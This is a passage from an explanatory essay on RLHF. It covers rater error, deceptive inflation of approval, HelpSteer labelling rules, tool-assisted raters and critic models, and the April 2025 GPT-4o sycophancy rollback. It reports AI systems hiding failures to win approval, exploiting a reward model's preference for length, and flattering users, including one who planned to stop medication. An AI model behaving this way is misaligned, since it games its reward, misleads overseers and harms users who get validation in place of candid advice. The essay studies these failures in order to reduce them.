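| Tries NumPy quietly | 3.0 | 0.75 |
| Tries NumPy with a long log | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Stops after Python | 1.0 | 1.5 |

The quiet installation is the best of the three NumPy choices, but training selects the long log. If the rater were instead 90% sure that silence meant success, stopping after Python would have an apparent value of 5.5, and the agent would get credit for a package it never tried to install.

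Labels from a rater with no preference about method can still produce a reward that depends on method and style. Suppose the CUDA rater cares only about what ends up installed. A logged failure and a hidden one are then both worth −4 to the rater. The logged failure also looks like −4, but the hidden one looks like (1 − 4) / 2 = −1.5, so the same result gets two different scores. OpenAI's robot hand misled raters in a similar way, by only appearing to grasp objects.

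### The theory applied to the reading questions

When answers are simply right or wrong, the equation for apparent value becomes

approval rate = accuracy + share of answers wrongly approved − share wrongly rejected.

With the Arena reward, approval rose by 9.4 points and accuracy fell by 1.8. Approval minus accuracy equals the share of answers wrongly approved minus the share wrongly rejected, so that difference grew by 11.2 points. The sum of those two shares, which is the rate of mistaken verdicts, grew by 7.4 points. Wrongly approved answers therefore rose by 9.3 points as a share of all answers, and wrongly rejected ones fell by 1.9, so nearly all of the policy's gain in approval came from deceptive inflation.

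The theory makes the strong assumption that raters weigh every possibility and calculate averages. It also assumes that their beliefs don't adjust to the policy. A perfect reasoner who knew exactly how often the agent hid failures would judge its average performance correctly.

Lang and colleagues also tried correcting the problem by including the rater's beliefs in the reward model's training. In four simulated cases where ordinary RLHF had failed, this method found the best policy in three, one of them by luck. It failed when the CUDA rater thought a hidden failure was as likely as not. A successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent had suppressed errors, so the labels can't show how the rater would value each case. The method also requires developers to know what raters believe about everything the raters can't see. It may be easier to let raters see more, for example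 by giving them search tools or a way to run the code.

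## HelpSteer: written instructions that ask raters to put correctness before style

Written instructions can also change how raters use the information they already have. Most developers reveal little about how they collect preference labels, but the chip company Nvidia has published both its labels and the instructions it gave raters. *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) released raters' scores for 10,681 pairs of replies. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025) added direct comparisons of these replies, and *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) added more than 40,000 further comparisons.

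### One annotation, from scores to justification

One of Nvidia's examples for raters is a request to describe photosynthesis and explain how light affects it and how plants adapt. Both replies are correct. The first is longer and divides the process into numbered stages, while the second covers similar ground in three short paragraphs. A rater handles such a pair in three steps:

1. The rater scores each reply from 0 to 4 for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Helpfulness is the overall grade.
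2. The rater decides which reply is better, and whether it is slightly better, better or much better. A rater can reject both replies as invalid but can't declare a tie, because Nvidia wanted raters to look closely at small differences.
3. The rater writes a justification, which in HelpSteer2-Preference averages about four sentences.

In the sample justification for this pair, the first reply is slightly better because "the style and formatting of the better response is preferred" and because it gives more facts. Nvidia thus shows raters an example in which two replies are equally correct and style helps decide the label.

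### Where style ranks

For HelpSteer2-Preference, Wang and colleagues told raters to consider instruction-following first, then correctness, formatting and clarity, in that order. Correctness therefore ranks above style but below following the prompt's instructions. In HelpSteer3, correctness also comes second, after overall helpfulness and ahead of clarity, length and complexity.

Under HelpSteer3's instructions, raters should weigh the impact of errors instead of counting them. Suppose a user asks who won the Euro 2024 football tournament. One reply correctly names Spain but gets the date and city wrong, while the other gets these right but names England. Raters should prefer the first, because the user mainly wanted to know the winner. If a question has no definite answer, raters should generally prefer a reply that makes this clear. That rule works against the dislike of hedging that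 Movva and colleagues found in other datasets.

According to the same instructions, length should usually have "no direct impact on preference ranking", but raters should slightly prefer the shorter of two replies that are otherwise tied. Nvidia therefore ranks style below correctness but still counts it. A reward model that learned the tie rule perfectly would give two equally correct replies different scores if they differed only in length, so it would fail the same-result test at the final answer.

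The scoring examples in HelpSteer2 have the same effect. In one, a user asks whether a paragraph contains any religious comments, "Yes or No". The reply "No" scores 4 for helpfulness and a full sentence with the same meaning scores 3, although both score 4 for correctness.

Style can also count as much as correctness in the strength of a preference. Raters should choose "much better" when one reply is correct and the other isn't, but also when readability and formatting differ greatly. Wang and colleagues found that their Bradley-Terry reward models worked best when they multiplied the loss for each pair by this strength:

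loss = −m × log logistic(r(chosen) − r(rejected)),

where m is 1 for slightly better, 2 for better and 3 for much better. A pair that differs only in layout can therefore have three times the weight of a slight preference, the same as a pair with one right and one wrong answer.

Developers can also change the order of priorities partway through a project. For InstructGPT, a 2022 forerunner of ChatGPT, OpenAI told raters to put helpfulness above truthfulness when they labelled training data. For the final evaluation, it told them to put truthfulness first. The reward model was therefore trained on labels that could favour a more helpful reply over a more truthful one.

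### Which raters and labels Nvidia kept

For HelpSteer2, Scale AI recruited about 1,000 raters in the United States. At least three people scored each reply, and two more joined when the first three disagreed strongly about helpfulness. Nvidia and Scale AI discarded about half of the annotations. HelpSteer3 drew on more than 6,400 raters from 77 countries and regions. Raters needed a relevant degree to rate science questions, experience as a software engineer to rate code, and fluency to rate replies in other languages. They could search the web but not use language models.

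Wang and colleagues measured agreement on preferences with a version of Cohen's kappa that penalises large disagreements most. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The raw labels scored 0.489. For each pair, they then kept the three most similar labels and dropped the pair if even those were more than two points apart. This raised kappa to 0.843. They also dropped the 22% of pairs whose average label rounded to zero, which raised it to 0.878. These figures are high partly because the researchers removed labels on which people disagreed.

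Dropping near-ties probably removes many pairs that raters could decide only by taste. But the outlier rule can discard the rating of the one person who checked the facts. In an invented example, four raters compare a confident wrong reply with a plain correct one, on a scale from −3 (the wrong reply is much better) to +3 (the correct reply is much better). Three believe the confident reply and answer −2, −2 and −1. The fourth looks up the claim and answers +3. Nvidia's rule drops the +3, the other labels average −1.67, and the dataset records the wrong reply as better.

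### What the scores and justifications have in common

The final preferences closely match the helpfulness scores, with a correlation of 0.90 between the preference and the difference in the two replies' helpfulness. Raters still consistently preferred one reply in 45.5% of pairs with equal helpfulness scores. For the other qualities, Wang and colleagues report correlations with the helpfulness score instead of the preference. The table shows these correlations alongside the agreement between raters, before and after quality control and filtering, and the share of justifications that a language model classified as discussing each quality.

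| Quality | Agreement, before and after | Correlation with helpfulness | Justifications that discuss it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.47 → 0.79 | 1 | 77.5% |
| Correctness | 0.47 → 0.79 | 0.94 | 61.4% |
| Coherence | 0.17 → 0.43 | 0.50 | 30.3% |
| Verbosity | 0.34 → 0.55 | 0.06 | 23.6% |
| Complexity | 0.29 → 0.43 | 0.18 | 8.0% |

The correlation of 0.94 suggests raters rewarded correctness above all, but the correctness score also covers completeness, so a true reply that leaves out a necessary detail loses points. The same person gave both scores in one sitting, and Hosking and colleagues found that a general impression can influence how people judge specific errors. Raters may have liked length in some replies and disliked it in others, so the near-zero figure for verbosity doesn't mean they ignored it.

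Only 5.9% of the justifications discussed stylistic qualities such as friendliness or persuasiveness, and 0.3% mentioned an authoritative tone. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that their instructions kept raters focused on substance. This evidence is weak because no comparison group worked under different instructions. Raters had also just scored correctness and coherence, so they had those terms in mind when they wrote. A rater who misses an error because a reply sounds assured would presumably praise its accuracy without mentioning its tone.

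Simpler word counts are even less reliable here. One Nvidia paper finds correctness-related words in 12.9% of HelpSteer2 justifications, and a later one finds them in 67.7%, apparently using the same word list.

### Length still affects the reward

In HelpSteer3, preferred replies were longer than rejected ones by 8.7% for general questions, 10.6% for science, 19.4% for code and 3.6% in the multilingual data. Some of the extra length may have been useful content, so these gaps don't prove that raters broke the rule about length.

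Wang and colleagues trained one reward model on the three English sets and another on the multilingual set. They tested both on RM-Bench, which pairs correct replies with versions that contain deliberate errors, sometimes just one wrong word. They then used each reward model to train Llama 3.3, whose replies on another benchmark, MT-Bench, had averaged 1,828 characters before this training.

| | English reward model | Multilingual reward model |
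|---|---|---|
| Prefers the correct reply when both are concise | 84.6% | 84.7% |
| Prefers the correct reply when only the wrong one is long | 59.8% | 78.3% |
| Average length of the policy's replies after training | 6,920 characters | 1,830 characters |

The policy trained with the English reward model wrote replies nearly four times as long as before, although the preferred replies in the data were at most a fifth longer than the rejected ones. When a user asked for a folk tune in a text-based notation, it also explained the notation, suggested software for playing the tune and gave tips on composing. Wang and colleagues say the policy exploited the reward model's tendency to score longer replies higher. They also argue that beginners may value the extra material and other readers can skip it.

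In a score that adds correctness and style, enough extra style can still outweigh an error, as in the formula for Arena votes. Raters can't prevent this just by following their instructions, because a policy may learn to use far more style than any reply they compared had.

The results for code suggest that instructions can also lead a reward model to reward style. Nvidia asked its code raters to consider comments and coding style as well as correctness. A reward model trained only on their labels chose the correct program in 54.8% of pairs on JudgeBench, a test of judging models, compared with 66.7% for one trained only on the science labels. The gap was smaller on RM-Bench, where the scores were 65.5% and 68.5%. Wang and colleagues suggest the gap arises because the tests measure only correctness, whereas their raters also judged how pleasant the code would be to work with. But the two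 sets of labels differ in subject as well as in instructions.

### Three attempts to change how people choose

To test whether instructions themselves change labels, researchers must randomly assign people to different instructions. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues ran several such experiments with the delivery game from the research on clips. They tried to make people judge either by partial return, the reward within a clip, or by regret, the amount lost through poor decisions. Some people saw the relevant quantity next to each clip, and others learned how to calculate it. A third set of experiments changed only the question, asking which path had "better immediate outcomes" or which reflected "better decision-making" instead of which path people preferred.

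The table shows whether each group's labels fitted the intended rule better than a control group's. The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the intervention had no effect.

| Intervention | People per group | Towards partial return | Towards regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Showing the quantity | 39 to 43 | Yes (p < 0.01) | Yes (p < 0.01) |
| Training, then rating the same game | 10 | Yes (p < 0.01) | Yes (p < 0.01) |
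| Training, then rating a new game | 10 | Yes (p < 0.01) | No |
| Changing the question | 9 | Yes (p < 0.05) | Not significantly |

The researchers describe the effect of changing the question as relatively small. In a version of the game that involved chance, neither of two new wordings significantly shifted people towards its intended rule, and one moved them towards regret instead.

The new game replaced the van with a spaceship and had different rewards. People who had learned to add up rewards kept doing so, but the labels from those who had learned to calculate regret fitted the regret rule no better than the control group's. The regret-trained group also reported more trouble focusing and following the rule, and the researchers suspect fatigue. The control group's labels already fitted regret fairly well, which left less room for improvement. Checking every claim in a long reply is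 probably at least as tiring as calculating regret on a small grid, so if the result carries over, raters of text may follow the simple parts of an instruction and neglect the laborious ones.

When raters followed a rule more closely, the learned reward didn't always improve either. In the original game, people trained on partial return gave labels that fitted it better, but the rewards learned from those labels led to comparatively poor driving. The researchers attribute this to the difficulty of recovering a reward from such labels, which instructions to raters would not solve on their own.

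### Justifications for choices that people did not make

Raters' written justifications might show whether they followed their instructions, if those justifications report why they chose as they did. Wu (2026) tested this in *Aligning to Illusions* by adapting a psychology experiment in which people fail to notice that someone has switched their choice. Fifty people read pairs of AI replies and picked the better one in each. On the next page, they saw the reply they had picked and were asked to justify their choice. In four trials per person, they saw the other reply instead, under a heading that said it was their choice.

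People failed to report the switch in 91% of the 200 trials, and 39 of the 50 participants missed all four switches. The justifications they wrote were indistinguishable from ordinary ones in length and timing. One participant had chosen a reply that traced Lucifer's title "morning star" to the planet Venus. After the switch, the page showed a reply that called Lucifer itself a planet, and the participant praised this reply as specific and accurate.

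Some justifications still matched the original choice, so their writers must have remembered something of it. Nine people described the switching afterwards but had not reported any of it while it was happening, so some participants may have noticed a switch and said nothing.

The experiment shows that people can write a plausible justification for a choice they never made. Raters' explanations can therefore be unfaithful, as a model's chain of thought can, and a justification that mentions correctness doesn't prove that correctness decided the label. The experiment doesn't show that preference labels are usually wrong, because each person had made a choice before the switch and ordinary rating software doesn't switch replies. The switch was also easy to miss because the justification page displayed one reply without a label, whereas HelpSteer raters write about both replies by number.

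Wu also tested how unreliable labels affect a reward model by reversing some at random. Reversing 10% lowered accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points, so a developer might not notice. When Wu reversed half, which left the labels with no information, the correlation between a reply's length and its reward rose from 0.16 to 0.39. Reversing the labels on the closest 30% of pairs did far more damage than reversing those on the clearest 30%. This supports Nvidia's decision to drop near-ties, where raters' choices are probably least stable.

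Justifications can still help if reviewers check the claims in them. A reviewer who checked the participant's praise for the Lucifer reply would find that the reply was wrong, whatever the reason for the praise. In the invented case of four raters, a reviewer who read the justification for the +3 could notice the error that the other three missed. But Wang and colleagues found that a reward model trained to write a justification before naming the better reply scored 88.1% on RewardBench, compared with 90.0% for a model trained to give only the verdict.

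### Filtering inconsistent raters

Nvidia removes labels that differ from other people's, but a rater can also be inconsistent with their own earlier answers. In the position paper *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) examined this inconsistency in two datasets of human judgements, PRISM and PluriHarms. Removing highly inconsistent raters shifted average ratings by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale and reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. The researchers conclude that the inconsistency pushes ratings in a particular direction, so collecting more of the same labels would not cancel it out.

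The reversals show how much the verdict depends on which raters are counted, but they don't show which verdict is right. People also have less settled views on harm than on whether a sum is correct, and Ghafouri and colleagues expect preferences to be more stable when one reply is clearly better. The 18.6% figure is therefore weak evidence about errors in HelpSteer's science labels. It is more relevant to close calls about tone or helpfulness, where a rater may come up with a preference only because the form requires an answer.

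A required justification wouldn't identify such raters, since Wu's participants easily wrote reasons when asked. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating questions in later sessions, rewording them and changing the order of the replies to see whether the answers stay the same. These checks miss raters who consistently apply a different standard. One person may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third easy to act on. Written justifications can show which meaning each rater has in mind.

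## Raters with tools: search, running code and written critiques

Nvidia's instructions put correctness before style, but raters can apply that rule only to errors they find. Developers can help raters find errors by showing them the sources behind an answer, letting them run code or giving them a written critique. These aids let raters check some of what they would otherwise have to guess, but the added material can itself become a cue that influences the rating.

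### Quotations beside the answer

OpenAI's *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) described an early system of this kind. It gave GPT-3 a text-only web browser and a command for saving quotations from the pages it visited. The model then wrote an answer from its quotations, and raters compared two answers, each shown with its own references. Nakano and colleagues reasoned that judging whether a passage supports a claim is much easier than finding out independently whether the claim is true. They also expected raters to agree more often. They didn't measure how much more accurate the labels became, and their main result was also based on preferences. People chose the best model's answers over answers by human users of the same browser 56% of the time.

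*Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) introduced GopherCite, a DeepMind system that could be made to quote its sources word for word. That rules out the invented quotations that misled people in the QuALITY experiment. Before stating a preference, raters marked whether each answer was a plausible reply and whether the quotation supported it. An answer failed the second test if the rater knew it was false or needed more information to be convinced. GopherCite's answers passed both tests on 80% of fact-seeking questions and 67% of questions that called for an explanation. When the system declined to answer the third of questions on which its confidence was lowest, these figures rose to 90% and 80%.

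A supported answer can still be false, because the source may be wrong or the quotation may be one-sided. For example, WebGPT drew on an unreliable source to answer whether someone who dreams of doing something and makes a wish will succeed. Its answer was that the power of thought can make a wish come true. Nakano and colleagues warn that their procedure rewards a model for picking references that raters will find convincing, even if these don't fairly represent the evidence.

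Quotations don't make an answer more faithful. GopherCite writes its answer first and then selects the quotation, and Menick and colleagues say they made no attempt to ensure that the quotation explains why the model gave the answer.

### Citations that don't support the claim

Many chatbots now search the web and cite pages in their replies. For *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) collected about 12,000 votes on such replies in a separate section of Chatbot Arena. They added features of the replies to the Bradley-Terry formula, as in style control, and found that voters favoured replies with more citations.

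To see whether the content of the citations mattered, they had a language model compare each claim in about 800 conversations with the page cited for it. The coefficient was 0.29 for the number of supporting citations and 0.27 for the number of irrelevant ones. An increase of one rescaled unit in either number gives a reply about a 57% chance of winning an otherwise even contest. The number of citations that contradicted their claims had no significant effect. Voters can count citations at a glance, but they have to open and read the cited page to check one.

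This is only a correlation, as with length in style control. Replies with many irrelevant citations may also be more thorough, and some of the pages classed as irrelevant were related to the claim but did not quite establish it.

Another experiment by Miroyan and colleagues suggests that voters respond to more than citations. They entered Gemini 2.5 Pro in the ordinary text arena with and without web search, and turned off inline citations so that these couldn't influence the votes. Neither version had a significant lead across 544 votes, but voters preferred the version with search on questions that asked for a fact (p = 0.012). The researchers attribute this preference to its more precise dates, names and statistics. Such details are a better sign of research than citations, but voters who don't check them are still relying on a cue.

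### Running the program before voting

People often misjudge code that they only read. *BigCodeArena* (Zhuo, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes a website of the same name where two unnamed models write a program for the same request and the site runs both. Users can click through the web page or game, edit the code and run it again before they vote. The site shows the two results only when both are ready, so that a faster model gains no advantage. WebDev Arena, from the operators of Chatbot Arena, also lets voters try the results, but only for websites built with one framework.

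In one of Zhuo and colleagues' examples, a user asks for a photo gallery that adapts to the size of the screen. Two programs written for this request both look reasonable as code, but when they run, one produces a working grid of sharp images and the other gives a worse result.

To check the users' votes, two experienced programmers reran the code from 470 conversations and voted without seeing the original choice. One agreed with 80.4% of the original votes and the other with 86.0%, and they agreed with each other 83.2% of the time. The programmers therefore agreed with the users about as often as they agreed with each other. Many of the disagreements were over pairs where both programs ran but handled input or error messages differently.

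These figures don't show how much running the code helped, because no group of users voted on the same programs from the code alone. BigCodeArena's ranking of models had a correlation of 0.68 with the ranking from coding questions on Chatbot Arena, where voters mostly read the replies. The two rankings therefore differed somewhat, but this is only indirect evidence that running the code affected votes, because the sites also had different users and requests.

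Zhuo and colleagues asked 15 AI judges to predict the users' votes with and without the programs' output, such as error logs and screenshots. Thirteen were more accurate with the output. The table shows three of the results.

| AI judge | Agreement with users, code only | Agreement with users, code and output |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 54.6% | 63.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 58.7% | 66.2% |
| InternVL3-78B | 57.3% | 46.8% |

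Here a judge is counted as right if it agrees with the user, even if the user chose the program with more faults. A screenshot shows how a page looks as well as whether it loads, so some of the improvement may come from better guesses about which design people liked. However, the design is often part of the result for a web page. One user, for example, first tested whether an event planner accepted a date and a name, then complained that it looked boring and asked for emojis and brighter colours.

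Running a program also reveals only the faults that someone triggers. In 72% of the recorded sessions, users interacted with the program for 30 seconds or less, which is long enough to notice a blank page but not a calculation that fails on unusual input. The programmers in Wen and colleagues' study missed many faults because they didn't trigger them, even with their own tests.

### A second model that looks for mistakes

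A written critique can direct a rater to a fault they would not have thought to test for. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, trained CriticGPT, a GPT-4-based model, to quote parts of an answer and comment on what was wrong with them. In one example, a program was supposed to open only files inside a folder called /safedir, and it checked whether the file's path began with "/safedir". CriticGPT wrote that files in a folder with a similar name, such as /safedir2, would also pass the check.

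CriticGPT learned through RLHF from raters' judgements of critiques, so it could in principle have learned to write critiques that only sounded expert. To guard against this, McAleese and colleagues paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code and describe them. Raters who compared critiques of that code knew about at least one real bug and could check whether each critique mentioned it. They agreed with each other considerably more often than raters who had no known bug to check for.

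CriticGPT found substantially more of the inserted bugs than contractors working alone, although the contractors had a median of five years' experience with Python, could run the code and typically spent about 50 minutes on each example. For mistakes ChatGPT had made itself, raters preferred CriticGPT's critique to a contractor's in 63% of comparisons.

CriticGPT also reported more nonexistent bugs, and more trivial ones, than the contractors did. Longer critiques caught more real bugs but had more false alarms. When contractors started from CriticGPT's draft and could delete or add comments, their critiques were more complete than those they wrote alone, and about as complete as the model's. These assisted critiques had fewer false alarms than the model's but more than the contractors' unaided ones.

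The researchers also ran the critic on ChatGPT training data that a rater had called flawless, most of which wasn't code. When the critic reported a problem, a second person reviewed the answer alongside the critique, and in 24% of these cases the problem substantially lowered the rating. Without critiques, second raters gave similarly low ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers. The gap shows that a critic can find answers worth rechecking, but it overstates how much a critique helps with a given answer, because the 24% comes only from answers the critic had singled out.

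Critiques did not significantly help contractors judge solutions to hard competition problems. The contractors had 20 minutes to choose between a program that passed the tests and one that failed, and could not run either. The critic rarely found the decisive bug. McAleese and colleagues also never trained a policy on labels from assisted raters, so they assume rather than show that finding more bugs leads to better training.

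### How much of the AI's opinion to show

Assistance can also make raters worse if they adopt the assistant's mistakes. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) studied this at Google DeepMind with 1,918 sentences from Gemini's replies that careful raters had marked as accurate or inaccurate. An AI fact-checker searched the web, selected quotations, explained its reasoning and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times per sentence and measured its confidence as the share of runs that agreed with the majority verdict.

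Individual people were right 75.1% of the time, majority votes of several people 80.6% and the AI 87.7%. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, it was right only 60.5% of the time, compared with 71.3% for the majority vote. Using people's verdicts on those 280 sentences and the AI's on the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

Jain and colleagues then showed different groups different parts of the AI's output for these difficult sentences. Only search results with selected quotations significantly improved accuracy overall. People in this group did not see the AI's verdict. When that verdict was right, they were right 79.3% of the time, compared with 71.3% for people without help. When it was wrong, the figures were 64.0% and 61.5%, so the quotations did not reduce accuracy. People who also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict were right about 85% of the time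 when the AI was right, but did significantly worse than unaided people when it was wrong. Raters shown only quotations have to reach their own conclusion instead of simply agreeing with the AI's.

The combined system's accuracy rose from 89.3% with unaided raters to 91.3% when raters saw quotations. Practice may explain part of the rise, because the unaided ratings came from an earlier round and many raters had gained experience since then. In a later round, individual raters' unaided accuracy had risen to 82.7%, and quotations no longer made a significant difference. Showing raters the verdict, reasoning and confidence now reduced their accuracy.

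### AI judges with search and code

AI judges can use the same tools. Findeis, Weers and colleagues (2025), in *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?*, built a judge that first checks whether a tool would help compare two replies. For factual text, it splits each reply into claims and searches the web for each one. For code and mathematics, it runs programs to check the work. If no tool seems useful, it uses an ordinary AI judge.

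To test the fact-checker, the researchers inserted errors into one of two long factual replies. With a simple prompt, GPT-4o picked the reply without the inserted errors in 63% of pairs, and adding the fact-checker raised this to 81%. But a more detailed prompt, which told GPT-4o to write its own answer first, raised accuracy to 78% without the fact-checker and 80% with it. A better prompt could therefore provide much of the apparent benefit of searching. Across all the tasks, tools helped in many cases but not all. The judge relies on its own reading of the search results, so an unreliable page can still mislead it.

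Human annotators picked the better reply in about 77% of the pairs where they chose one, but 18% of their answers were ties. One reply in each pair contained inserted errors, so a tie was also a miss, and counting ties this way lowers their accuracy to about 63%.

*Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) combined labels from people using tools with labels from language models. Annotators had to use a search engine for comparisons that depended on facts, and have a language model run the code for those that depended on a program. They could consult AI assistants but had to make the final decision themselves. Language models then labelled many more pairs, using similar human-labelled pairs as examples. Later, reward models and AI judges filtered tens of millions of existing pairs without further human work, leaving 26 million for training.

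Liu and colleagues trained reward models on labels from three versions of the human labeling procedure to measure its effect. The starting model averaged 71.0 across several benchmarks.

| What annotators had | Average score of the reward model |
|---|---|
| The conversation and two replies | 71.4 |
| Also a description of the task and guidance on what to look for | 72.1 |
| Also search, code execution and AI assistants | 74.2 |

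The tools added 2.1 points, more than the written guidance did. The same annotators labelled a different set of pairs under each condition, but reward models trained on the three sets beforehand differed by at most 0.6 points. The experiment didn't measure the effects of search, code execution and the AI assistants separately. In another comparison, filtering by language models without human examples improved the score by only 0.1.

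Style still affected the finished reward models. The main 8-billion-parameter version chose the correct reply in 97.0% of RM-Bench pairs when style favoured that reply, and in 86.5% when style favoured the wrong one. For INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B, a much larger earlier model, the figures were 92.1% and 54.0%.

### A hundred pairs

Better checking can reduce the influence of style only modestly, because style still decides between replies that are both correct. In an invented example, a rater compares 100 pairs of replies. In 40 pairs, one reply is correct and the other contains an error, and in the other 60 both are correct. The rater always chooses the correct reply after spotting an error, and otherwise goes by style. The rater spots 60% of the errors without help and 85% with a search tool, so the tool reduces the number of pairs decided by style from 76 to 66.

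| What decides the label | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| An error that the rater spots | 24 | 34 |
| Style, because the rater misses the error | 16 | 6 |
| Style, because both replies are correct | 60 | 60 |

If the wrong reply has the better style in half of the missed cases, the tool reduces the number of labels that favour a wrong reply from 8 to 3, but style still decides 66 labels, compared with 76 before. Even with a tool that exposed every error, style would decide 60. If the models improve until only 20 pairs contain an error, style decides 88 labels without the tool and 83 with it.

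False alarms could add a different kind of mistake. If the tool flagged a nonexistent error in 3 of the 60 pairs where both replies were correct, and the rater believed it, those three labels would depend on neither correctness nor style.

Ties would do more about the 60 pairs than a better tool. Nakano and colleagues let WebGPT's raters call two answers equally good, and trained the reward model to give each answer a 50% chance in such a pair. The loss is then

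−½ log logistic(r(reply 1) − r(reply 2)) − ½ log logistic(r(reply 2) − r(reply 1)),

which is lowest when the two scores are equal. If the rater declared a tie in all 60 pairs, training on them would teach the reward model to ignore differences in style between correct replies. It would also teach the reward model to ignore a clearer explanation, unless the rater counted clarity as part of the result.

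## GPT-4o in April 2025: when tone is part of the product

Many users would count clarity, warmth and wit as part of the result, so it could be reasonable to reward a model for them. An April 2025 update to ChatGPT shows the risk. OpenAI had trained the model partly on whether users liked its replies, and withdrew the update within days because the model flattered people.

### Four days in April

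On Thursday, 24 April, OpenAI began releasing the update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. It finished the next day. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company could see by Sunday that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before a conversation. On Monday it started restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

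OpenAI wrote that, besides flattering users, the model validated doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), describes a user who mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea. ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". When another user wrote that he was going to stop taking his medication, the reply began "I am so proud of you" (*OpenAI to make ChatGPT less creepy*, SiliconANGLE, 2025).

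In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed the model's "overly supportive but disingenuous" replies on too much attention to short-term feedback.

### Adding thumbs to the reward

OpenAI trains its chat models on several reward signals at once, which measure whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, follow its written principles, and please users. The April update added another signal, based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under ChatGPT's replies. It also changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. The company's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the primary reward signal, which had been "holding sycophancy in check".

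An added signal can do this even if the weight of the primary one stays the same. OpenAI hasn't published its formula, but suppose that

total reward = primary reward + w × thumbs reward.

Suppose a candid reply has a primary reward of 2.0 and a thumbs reward of 0.4, while a flattering reply has 1.6 and 0.8. If the thumbs reward is given a weight of w = 0.5 and added to the primary reward, the candid reply scores higher, 2.2 to 2.0. With w = 1.5, the flattering reply scores higher, 2.8 to 2.6. Lambert (2025) adds in *Sycophancy and the art of the model* that reinforcement learning tends to raise whichever reward is easiest to raise, and agreeing with people is presumably easier than giving them better advice.

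A user who clicks thumbs-up judges one reply without seeing an alternative, so the click is not a preference label. It also reflects things a comparison would cancel out because they are the same for both replies, such as the topic or the user's mood. And when a reply is flattering, the user has no candid reply beside it to show what the praise left out. Lambert infers that OpenAI trained a reward model to predict these clicks, and wonders who regularly clicks thumbs-up. A thumbs-up is harder to interpret than a thumbs-down, which people click when they are frustrated. OpenAI too says that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

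### What the tests before release measured

Before the release, OpenAI's automated tests of mathematics, coding, chat performance and personality generally looked good. The company also ran A/B tests, giving a small share of users the new model and comparing their reactions with those of other users. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that these users preferred the replies of the version known internally as HH and were more likely to come back to it daily.

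OpenAI's Model Behavior team, which was responsible for ChatGPT's tone, tried HH and warned that it was too eager to validate the user and keep the conversation going. OpenAI later said that some expert testers had thought the model "felt" slightly off. Its hands-on testing didn't explicitly cover sycophancy, and none of the tests required for a release measured it. The company gave more weight to the favourable numbers than to these impressions, which it later called the wrong decision.

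Fortune reported at the time that OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's public description of how its models should behave, instructed ChatGPT not to be sycophantic about either subjective or objective questions. But a written principle affects training only through the rewards and tests that developers build from it.

In its first statement, OpenAI promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight. The effect depends on how a developer measures that satisfaction. Daily return is a longer-term measure than a click, and it favoured HH as well. In a month-long study of 981 people by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Heavy use may not have caused this, since unhappy people may turn to a chatbot more often. Either way, a return visit is poor evidence that the last visit helped. A reward based on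 return visits would depend on something that happens after the reply, as Silver and Sutton recommend, but a model could still exploit it by flattering users.

### Style as delivered value

People can still have good reason to like a reply for its tone. Someone who asks for a condolence note or a poem wants the text itself, and a condolence note has to sound kind. A pupil who asks for a lesson needs more than the answer, and someone who wants to talk through a bad day may not be asking for information.

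In *Beyond “Just Style”*, Lambert defends this position in general terms. He argues that style is bound up with the information itself, and so rejects the complaint that RLHF is "just style transfer". *Sapiens*, for example, retold familiar material and became a bestseller. He also attributes the high Arena scores of Meta's Llama 3 chat models to their personality, which was livelier, more succinct and cleverer than that of their rivals. He writes that if RLHF only made models more fun, "that is delivered value".

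Lambert illustrates the effect by comparing how two versions of an open model, Tülu 3, explain what RLHF is. The version trained on preferences gives similar information to the version without that training, but at greater length and in numbered points under headings. Some readers will find this answer easier to use. Another reason for the length, he says, is that long answers can feel thorough or trustworthy to people who judge them quickly. He also says many developers took chattiness too far. In 2023, Alibaba's Qwen team reported that DPO had improved its models' results in human preference tests but worsened their benchmark results.

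Lambert's two explanations for length differ in how the reader benefits. The layout itself helps a reader who finds numbered points easier to follow, but trusting an answer because it is long helps only if the answer is right.

### Three roles and a test

A stylistic feature can therefore play one of three roles. Users may want it for itself, as with kindness in a condolence note. They may take it as evidence of a quality they haven't checked, which makes it a cue. It may also raise the reward when users neither want it nor take it as evidence, as jargon did in the tests by Bharadwaj and colleagues.

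One question helps to tell the roles apart: would the user still prefer the feature after learning the facts and the consequences? A cue loses its use once the user knows what it was supposed to indicate, whereas a quality that the user wants for itself keeps its appeal. In symbols, suppose that a user's score for a reply is

r = a × (estimated chance that the reply is right) + w × style,

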